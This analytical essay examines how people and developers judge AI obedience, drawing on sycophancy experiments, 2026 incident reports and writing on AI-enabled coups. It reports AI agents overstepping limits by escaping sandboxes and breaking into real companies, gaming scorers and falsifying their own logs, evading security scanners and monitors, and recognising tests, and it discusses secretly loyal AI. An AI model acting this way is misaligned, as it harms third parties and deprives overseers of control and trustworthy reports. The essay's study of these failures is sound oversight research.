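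Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how selected facts can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly well. Suppose a woman sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind them. She thinks it equally likely that the rule is "any three even numbers", which is correct, or "even numbers that go up by two". She tells a chatbot that she favours the second, and it gives her another example that fits, 8-10-12. If she thinks that only one in ten random sequences of even numbers would go up by two, she should now put the chance that her rule is right at

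(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%.

After a second example of the same kind, she calculates that she should be 99% sure. Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumed the examples were random. The chatbot picked them to match her guess, so they are not evidence of which rule is true.

Batista and Griffiths gave this puzzle to 557 people. Participants guessed the rule three times and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. A chatbot gave them a new sequence between guesses.

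| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. It raised confidence only slightly, whereas random examples made people far less confident, because many of the examples did not fit their guesses. Most people who saw random examples still failed to find the rule, but they had good reason to doubt their answers. No group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the ordinary chatbot was worse than no help.

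Conlon and Schwardmann did include such a group, and their results are more encouraging. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then talked to a chatbot for a few minutes, and for others they decided alone.

The ordinary chatbots supported the user's first inclination in 62% of their arguments, yet people moved away from it. Talking to the chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite inclinations by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. On questions with a correct answer, it also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

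The chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment could supply useful information, which probably explains much of the difference between its results and those of the number puzzle. A chatbot can explain a tax table to a confused user even if it agrees with her too readily. In the puzzle, the chatbot contributed only examples, and the ordinary chatbot chose them badly. A ruler asking about an untested weapon, or an officer asking about a coup, is probably in a situation more like the puzzle solver's, because the chatbot has little evidence beyond what the user has told it.

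Conlon and Schwardmann also accept that flattery may do more harm when a decision touches people's identity or pride. Quarrels are one example. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more neutral AI model. A larger version of the study, with 2,405 participants, appeared in *Science*. According to The Decoder's report on that version, a single exchange with a flattering model made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve the conflict. Telling them that the reply came from an AI made no difference.

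### Confidence in work done with AI

People who use AI may also overrate what they produce with it. The closest evidence in these experiments comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who measured how certain participants were that they had made the right decision. On questions with a correct answer, participants' certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. This may not be overconfidence, because their answers also improved. The two changes were similar in size, but certainty and error are on different scales, so the similarity does not show that the improvement justified the added certainty.

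Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a more flattering chatbot, which they told to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of arguments that supported participants rose to 77%. People became more certain with this version than with the ordinary chatbots. Their errors also fell by less, though this difference was not always statistically significant.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, whereas participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues preferred flattering chatbots. The studies used different comparisons. Rathje's team compared flattering chatbots with ones that challenged people's beliefs, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared them with ordinary chatbots, which already agreed with people a good deal. People may like some flattery but not want more than ordinary chatbots already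 give.

Neither experiment measured how people judge a longer project, such as a war plan or a computer program that they wrote with an AI system over several weeks. Someone who has spent that long on something takes more pride in it, but has also had more chances to find its faults.

### Trust in accuracy and trust in obedience

In all of these experiments the AI could only give advice or information, so participants had to judge whether it was right, but never whether it would stay within its orders. A targeting system that recognised aircraft perfectly might still fire without permission.

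To study how much people trust an AI system to obey, researchers would have to let one act on participants' behalf. They could set a limit that the system sometimes breaks, and ask participants beforehand how likely it is to respect that limit. Comparing the estimates with the system's behaviour would show whether people are overconfident that it will obey, and whether their overconfidence grows after they watch it complete tasks that give it no reason to disobey.

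Such an experiment could also test whether people mistake agreeableness for obedience. Rathje's participants thought chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased, and some users might also assume such chatbots would follow orders. A chatbot's agreement with a user's views would be no better evidence of obedience than the silence of Yazov's generals was in 1991.

None of these studies tested heads of government or company chiefs. The cadets came closest to military decision-makers, but they were about 22 years old and not yet officers. Leaders have staff to check an AI system's advice, but if the experiments on power are right, their position may also make them more confident in their own judgment. The head of an AI company probably knows far more about AI than almost anyone in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. That knowledge could protect against automation bias, but it is not evidence of what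 a particular new system will do when its orders conflict with the goals it has learned.

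## How AI developers have judged the obedience of their own systems

AI companies usually publish an assessment of a new model's behaviour when they release the model. In 2025 and 2026, several also published accounts of models that had exceeded their instructions. Comparing the assessments with these accounts shows where even experts misjudged AI.

### Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users in public on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without permission, which would mean that Grok had followed the instructions it was given. The company published the instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

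On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Four days later Grok praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. The update included instructions to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and Grok had echoed extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please users.

xAI had misjudged how Grok would interpret an instruction, not whether Grok would follow it. Powerful people make a similar error when they overestimate how well their subordinates have understood them. Kryuchkov's error in 1991 was different, because Alpha's officers understood his order and refused it.

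Users spotted Grok's behaviour within hours because it happened in front of them, but companies took much longer to notice what their models did in private tests.

### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

By 2026 companies were building agents, which are AI systems that use a computer to work on a task for hours or days with little supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes one such model that staff had been using on hard problems. It behaved in ways that OpenAI had not detected when testing it before use.

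In one task, OpenAI told the model to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the public contest it was working on had a rule that entrants post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way past the barrier meant to keep it off the internet, then followed the contest rule. Earlier models had given up at the barrier. Their good behaviour was therefore partly due to a lack of persistence, and OpenAI could not count on it to last as the models improved.

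In another case, a security scanner blocked the model. The model then disguised what it was sending to get past the scanner, and told the user it was doing so.

OpenAI withdrew access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs, and added a monitor that follows a whole job and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. One of the actions it judged minor was an attempt to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which failed because the command timed out.

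OpenAI then restored limited access and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. On the day it published this, its security staff found evidence that OpenAI agents had broken into another company. OpenAI has not said that the same model was responsible, and its statement may well be true of the model it described, which staff were using under close monitoring. The agents that broke in were running in a test where nobody had turned on such monitoring.

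### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 exercises. To measure the models' full ability, it turned off the safeguards that protect its public products and relied instead on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got around the isolation. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, looking for help in passing the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

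OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it list several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The news did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
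| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in the test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had crashed a shared service and taken control of it | Repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to credentials stolen from Hugging Face | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

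About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. The responders knew on 27 June that agents were using a shared service as a message board, but the leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not know the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

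Rulers often miss bad news because their subordinates are afraid to deliver it. OpenAI's account points instead to unclear rules about who should be told what. But California, which sued the company in November, alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has yet ruled on that claim.

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents joined even after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task,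 while others refused.

Most of the agents on the message board had already cheated to get the answers they needed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they thought it would reject answers they had not reached in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the researchers evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. Agents can therefore sometimes alter the records that a developer reads to judge their obedience.

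The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that the report disclosed any important removals. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings, so the dates in the table are based on OpenAI's own account.

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An unsolved exercise was therefore about

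(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. An agent that can finish its task honestly has little reason to break the rules, so thousands of completed tasks are weak evidence of what it will do with an impossible one. They resemble the 100 ordinary orders that a general would carry out whether or not he was willing to fire on a crowd.

OpenAI's training had also encouraged the behaviour. When the company reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model, it found that the model had increasingly probed the limits of its environment and had sometimes been rewarded for cheating.

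OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, if they had been running. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls of its public products. Both findings suggest that OpenAI's mistake was partly to leave good safeguards switched off. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well against a new kind of failure.

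### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. By the next day it had found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests.

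The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued, in some runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong if the internet were real, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was not, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

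On 30 July Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. It also expressed "cautious optimism", partly because the newest model had stopped.

Anthropic withdrew much of this in a later assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, making it clearer that the internet was real. The model was then more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it continued until the evidence was unambiguous. When they reran the research model, it usually continued its attack, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

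Anthropic reached its first verdict in about a week. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of this kind of incident could take weeks or months. Anthropic reasonably wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but it could have published the facts and left the question of cause open.

Anthropic was also slow to notice the incidents. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, points out that the earliest of the three went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

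Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misconduct this severe. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, itself an AI model, would have caught two of the first three incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the record of that incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it too accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. It flagged about half after the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only its actions.

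Outside testers found similar problems. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code.

### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make test results misleading, much as an inspection misleads a general whose soldiers know he is coming.

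In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from its user. Covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the model also remarked more often in its written reasoning that it was being tested. In one experimental training run, the share of test cases with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they added them, so some of the improvement came from the model recognising that it was being tested.

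A small calculation shows why such a rise matters. Suppose a model breaks its orders 10% of the time when it does not recognise a test and 1% of the time when it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%.

If a later version recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate of disobedience falls to 2.8%. The developer would think disobedience had fallen by two-thirds, although the model still breaks its orders 10% of the time in real use. A model may also recognise more tests than it mentions, because models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour.

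Newer measurements from Anthropic show the opposite effect. Anthropic built simulations that resembled its own incidents and had an automated auditor try to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how much the results reveal about real use.

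Recognising a test made o3 behave better but seems to have made the Claude models behave worse, probably because the tests asked for different things. Apollo's tests gave o3 chances to be dishonest, and a model that detects signs of a test has reason to be honest. In a hacking exercise, an attack on a fake target harms nobody, so a model that treats everything as fake has less reason to hold back.

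Developers who rely on simulations can judge a model too harshly or too leniently, because some of the misconduct they see occurs only when the model thinks the stakes aren't real, and some of the good behaviour only when it thinks someone may be watching. A model can also mistake the real world for a test, as Mythos 5 did.

### Pauses, a delayed release and a changed rating

The same companies sometimes took precautions that significantly disrupted their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several steps taken before the July disclosures. In February the company discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its main training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security,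 reliability and privacy work.

These precautions left a gap because Anthropic had not extended its closest monitoring to most of its tests, especially those run by contractors. In the reverse of automation bias, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in training longer. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its outside security tests of unreleased models, and for several weeks it paused the riskier parts of its training.

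OpenAI paused part of its training too. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had moved resources to safety after the break-in. OpenAI said the work had caused significant costs and delays. In September, despite the new controls, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the strengthened systems and found flaws for OpenAI to fix.

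In August OpenAI was also delaying the release of its next model, Astra, while it re-evaluated its safety practices, according to Axios. The company said it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of the break-in and partly because of what Astra could do. The changes were therefore partly a response to disobedience it had already seen and partly a precaution.

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The rating was "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in a risk report of 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, when the rating was still "very low", and Opus 5.5 in September, after it had changed to "low".

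The break-ins may not explain the change, because the August report covered the period up to 15 July, before Anthropic had discovered any of them. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems, but Anthropic did not know this when it gave the February rating. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, so it does not prove the rating wrong, but Anthropic made that judgment without important evidence that was in its own files.

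Anthropic gave no probability for either its "very low" rating or its later "low" rating, so nobody can check their calibration. Its estimate rose tenfold if the ratings mean one chance in 10,000 and one in 1,000, but only doubled if they mean 1% and 2%.

More incidents have become public since October. That month, METR and Redwood reported finding new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

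Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that Anthropic disclosed further incidents on 9 October, including one in which an agent submitted a federal form after being told not to. If this brief trade-press account is accurate, the agent broke a direct order, which is more serious than taking a step nobody had thought to forbid.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. If so, an attempt to make the model more obedient had an effect its developers did not foresee.

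### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In February 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them.

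The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement. He also said it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. When Anthropic did not change its position, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

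The two sides' statements about reliability barely conflict. Amodei said that Claude was not ready for fully autonomous weapons, and Parnell did not say that it was. They disagreed about who should decide. In court, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if the company thought the military had crossed its limits. Anthropic answered that it could not do so once the military was running the model.

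The government also worried about obedience, but it feared that Claude would obey Anthropic instead of the armed forces. A model could pass every test of whether it follows its developer's intentions, and a general who has bought it could still consider it unreliable.

Amodei's doubts are more credible because Anthropic put government business at risk by voicing them, when a company usually gains by exaggerating its product's reliability. Anthropic may also have hoped to win the trust of other customers. But a developer that publicly doubts its own model for one use can still overrate it for another, as Anthropic did with its security tests in the same year.

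### How representative the incidents are

Companies and journalists report break-ins, but not the millions of jobs in which an agent did as it was told. The seven test runs behind Anthropic's four incidents were about one in every 69 million of the records it scanned. Few of those records involved an agent with an impossible task and an open internet connection, so the low rate is weak evidence that the models obey in those conditions. When Anthropic recreated the conditions and had its auditor push for bad behaviour, Mythos 5 did serious harm in 82% of runs. The chance that a model will obey in a new situation depends on how often the situation gives it an incentive to overstep, which developers have found hard to predict, so neither figure measures that chance.

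Failures can also go unreported. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and the organisations it could reach had not noticed that Claude had broken in. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than the company had made public. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

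The same bias affects the evidence about developers' judgment. If an engineer wrongly lets a test continue, the mistake may end up in a report on a break-in, but stopping a harmless test only delays the company by a few days and is soon forgotten. OpenAI has also been too cautious, since it says its first safeguards for the long-running model interrupted work unnecessarily. The published cases show that developers were sometimes too confident, but not how often.

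Most of the agents overstepped their task to complete it. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that Claude had goals beyond its assignment or tried to hide what it had done. In this respect, the models were more like Guderian, who kept his tanks moving in 1940 because he wanted to win, than Prigozhin, who turned on the state that paid him. The Hugging Face agents are harder to classify. They were also trying to pass their test, but some put the group's projects ahead of their own tasks, and some falsified the records OpenAI would use to judge them.

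The developers were running tests and selling products, and none of them is known to have ordered a model to help seize power. They could also stop when something went wrong. OpenAI lost weeks of training by pausing, a small loss compared with what Yoon or Kryuchkov would have faced for calling off an operation halfway through.

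## Whether the historical pattern carries over to people who control AI

Yazov and Yoon needed soldiers to carry out their plans. A leader with sufficiently advanced AI might need very few, but he would have to judge whether the AI would obey him. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a leader could reach that position.

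### Replacing people who might refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fire their weapons and officials to carry out his decrees, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could remove this limit by doing the soldiers' and officials' jobs. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The AI of April 2025, when they wrote, was far from this, but many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

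A head of state could openly seek robot soldiers that obey him, since a commander in chief has a respectable reason to ask for this. The chief executive of an AI company would have to hide the attempt. He might order the company's AI systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would make its successors loyal to him too, and the armed forces would eventually use them.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in crisis hurriedly buys robot soldiers. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson and his co-authors worry that the robots would sometimes carry out an illegal order. The robots would also sometimes refuse one, which would worry a head of state who was planning a coup, because he could not tell from their training when they would refuse.

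The argument holds whether or not the AI is loyal. If developers can control an AI's goals, a leader could have them make it loyal to him. If they try this and fail without noticing, he might attempt a coup with an AI that only pretends to be loyal. Davidson and his co-authors think a leader would be less likely to attempt one with an AI that was obviously disobedient. They do not estimate how often a leader would be wrong to trust his AI, because they are mainly concerned with the danger to everyone else, which exists either way.

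The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenarios, tells a fuller story about a company chief in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The story assumes that AI ends up with the goals its developers intend, and also that nobody can confidently assess an AI's goals. The group admits that these two assumptions are in tension. Developers who can't tell what goals an AI has will struggle to make sure it has the right ones. The chief executive in the story turns out to be right about his AI, but he had no good way of knowing that he was.

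The group's members estimated a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI does not itself take over. Their estimates therefore exclude cases where a leader trusts an AI that is using him to take over.

### Trust without anyone to check it

A leader who uses AI to seize power depends on it most when he has the fewest people to check it. He has to trust it with the forces or computers that matter most. In ordinary use he could have people watch the AI, but most people would oppose his plan, so he can't tell them what to watch for and has to keep away anyone who might find out.

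The AI Futures Project describes how this might happen inside a company. The chief executive doesn't know how to give an AI a secret loyalty, and he is afraid to ask his engineers about something that may be treason. Instead, he asks a version of the company's AI that never refuses and keeps no record of their conversations. It tells him that the main obstacle is the automated monitors, which report suspicious activity to human staff. He pretends to be investigating spies and persuades a few submissive employees to give him the access he lacks. He then has the monitors disabled while copies of the AI retrain its successor.

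The company had installed those monitors partly to catch misbehaving AI systems. When the chief executive disables them to hide his plot, he also loses his best evidence of whether the AI is doing what he asked. The story is fiction, but monitoring can also be missing when no one is hiding a plot. OpenAI had not turned on its closest monitoring during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

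Older plots needed many participants, and some of them objected. Yeo says he told Yoon that martial law could not work. The German navy's submarine plan was also secret, but Helfferich read it and found several ways it could fail. A plot that needs almost no people may have no such critic. But lacking critics may matter less than it seems, because Yoon and the Kaiser went ahead despite the objections.

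The leader may also ask an AI for advice he once got from people. Forethought suggests that a head of state with a powerful AI adviser could ask it whether the army's AI systems are loyal enough to support a coup. If the adviser and the army's systems come from the same model, any disloyalty in those systems may also be present in the adviser. A loyal adviser would tell him that the systems are loyal, but a disloyal one might say the same to get him to attempt the coup.

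Even an AI adviser with no aims of its own may slant its advice towards what its user wants. In the AI Futures Project's story, the chief executive grows more convinced the more he discusses his plan with the AI. Similarly, people in the number puzzle grew more confident when a chatbot gave them examples that fitted their guesses.

*Loyalty Capture* (2026), an experiment on company decisions, found a different kind of bias in 5,757 trials with eight leading models from eight laboratories. When a model reported to the chief executive and his bonus was at stake, it cut long-term investment to increase short-term earnings. No one had instructed it to favour him, and it often did not mention that his bonus was a conflict of interest. The effect vanished in a comparison where the measure behind the bonus was irrelevant to the decision.

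This result gives some support to the idea that a leader planning a coup could have a loyal AI, since it suggests that a model may take its superior's side without being told to. But the models put the chief executive's bonus ahead of the company's interests, and an adviser that puts a leader's immediate wishes first may play down the chance that his plan will fail. The experiment did not test that, since nobody asked the models to judge whether another AI would obey. Telling the models outright to disregard the bonus partly corrected their behavior, and worked better than general disclosure or a reminder about other stakeholders. A leader might likewise get better advice by telling the adviser to ignore what he hopes to hear.

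Copies of one model also decide less independently than human commanders do. Deng could lose General Xu and still take Beijing because other commanders made their own decisions. If a thousand robots run the same model and receive the same order, they come close to making a single decision. Adding more robots then helps about as little as firing more interceptors that share a fault. Forethought warns of a similar problem with security flaws, because a single AI company that designed most of an army's systems might reuse the same software in all of them.

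A leader could hedge by using models from several companies, but he would then depend on systems that other people had trained and could inspect. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says it could be enough for a plotter if 10% of the army's AI systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Fewer systems would then have to obey the plotter, but he would also have to predict correctly that the rest would stand aside.

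The decisive order is also hard to test in advance. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith notes that tests are most reliable when they resemble the conditions of real use. But a system in real use has more influence over the world than one in a test, and a sophisticated system might notice the difference. A developer can simulate an order to arrest a parliament, but he can't give the AI actual control of the capital as a test. Leaders have the same problem with generals, because obedience to ordinary orders is weak evidence of how a general will respond to an extraordinary one. An AI adds a new problem, because it may behave well in the simulation in order to be given real control.

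### What a controller can learn about a machine

Despite these problems, people who control AI have ways to judge obedience that no ruler has had with an army. Yoon could not ask his colonels whether they would obey without revealing his plan. A developer can test ten thousand times whether a model would obey an order to drag lawmakers out of their chamber, varying the words and settings and using a fresh copy each time that remembers nothing of the earlier tests. Unless the model can send messages out, none of the copies can warn anyone.

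Developers can also record everything a model does and read much of its written reasoning, whereas Yazov could judge only by his generals' silence. AI agents have sometimes falsified their records, but a general's private thoughts leave no record at all. Developers can also examine how a model came to be the way it is. Forethought recommends auditing models for hidden aims and suggests giving auditors access to a model's internal workings, training data and training code. It proposes these audits as a protection against leaders, but a company chief could use the same methods to check a system before relying on it.

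Davidson and Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, discuss how much they should reassure him. Filan argues that a company chief who creates a secretly loyal AI should find his own success alarming, because he has shown that an AI can hide its real aims from everyone who tests it, and it could be hiding other aims from him.

On AXRP, Davidson replies that being able to deceive is different from wanting to. He adds that passing the outside auditors' tests may not even show that the AI could deceive its maker, because the company would have taught it how to pass them. To deceive the company as well, the AI would have to pass harder tests that it had never seen. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become possible well before an AI can hide aims of its own, because a large research effort can teach an AI more than it could work out for itself on the spot.

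Davidson's reply is convincing if the company keeps some tests hidden from the AI, which is easiest while people write the tests. In the AI Futures Project's story, copies of the AI do most of the company's research and also watch over it, and the chief executive has turned some of the watchers off. A leader who relies on AI to build the loyalty, write the tests and report the results loses most of the advantage Davidson describes.

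A head of state is usually in a weaker position than a company chief. He buys the system, so he depends on the company's account of it. He must also consider whether the system is secretly loyal to the company. Davidson expects armies to use hundreds of different AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than robots that replace soldiers one for one. He thinks even the company might find it very hard to ensure control over all the systems. A president who had tested every system separately could still be wrong about what they would do together.

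### What a passed test is worth

The value of a test depends on how often a disobedient system would pass it. Suppose a controller thinks there is an 80% chance that his AI would obey the decisive order. He simulates the order, and the AI obeys. An obedient system always passes this test, and a disobedient one passes 5% of the time. He should now put the chance that it is obedient at

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 98.8%.

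If a disobedient system would pass 90% of the time, the result should be

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 81.6%.

In both cases he sees an AI that did as he asked. If he believes he has the good test but has the bad one, he will put the chance of disobedience at 1.2% when it should be 18.4%, about 15 times as high. His starting estimate and arithmetic are sound, but he has misjudged the test, just as the ruler misjudged his engineers' reports when he took them for honest ones and they were written out of fear.

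Which figure is more realistic depends on why the AI would disobey. Forethought wants developers to train models to follow the law and refuse to take part in a coup. A model that refuses for this reason has no motive to hide it, so it would probably refuse in the simulation too, making the test a good one. This kind of disobedience surprised Kryuchkov, but it should be easier to discover in an AI than it was in Alpha's officers.

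A model that seeks power for itself has good reason to obey in the simulation. Carlsmith considers this one of the main differences between AI and other dangerous technologies. Aircraft and nuclear plants can fail, but they don't deceive their testers. If an AI is better at deceiving its testers than they are at catching it, its good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence that it is safe. A test that is good at finding a law-abiding AI that would refuse can therefore still be bad at finding a treacherous one.

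Repeating a test may add little evidence, because a disobedient system may pass by recognising that it is being tested, and a system that recognises one simulation will often recognise the next. If a disobedient system had a separate 90% chance of passing each time, 29 passes in a row would be slightly better evidence than one pass on the good test. But if nine out of ten disobedient systems recognise every test and pass, and the tenth always fails, 29 passes are no better evidence than one pass on the same test.

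| Tests passed in a row | Chance it is obedient, if each test is a separate chance to catch it | Chance it is obedient, if 90% of disobedient systems recognise every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 92.0% | 81.6% |
| 29 | 98.8% | 81.6% |

In the right-hand column, the controller learns nothing from tests after the first. Ten thousand successes would look impressive in a report to him, but they would be no better evidence than one. He would do better to look for evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves when tested, such as an inspection of its internal workings.

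All these figures start from an 80% chance of obedience, and no one knows the right starting point for a real system. The 2026 record doesn't provide one, because the agents that broke out of their tests had not been ordered to seize power.

### Why people might use a disobedient system

Carlsmith asked more generally why anyone would deploy an AI that would seek power its designers never meant it to have. People would have strong reasons not to. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that killed cats, and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner led to about $20 billion in direct costs. An AI disaster could also kill the people who approved the system, and their families.

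Carlsmith begins with how decision-makers could be wrong about an AI system's safety. They may have looked for problems carelessly or lacked the tools to find them, the AI may have misled them, or conditions may change after deployment. He doesn't expect people to deploy systems that openly misbehave, because those systems are useless. He worries about systems that do excellent work and behave well in every test.

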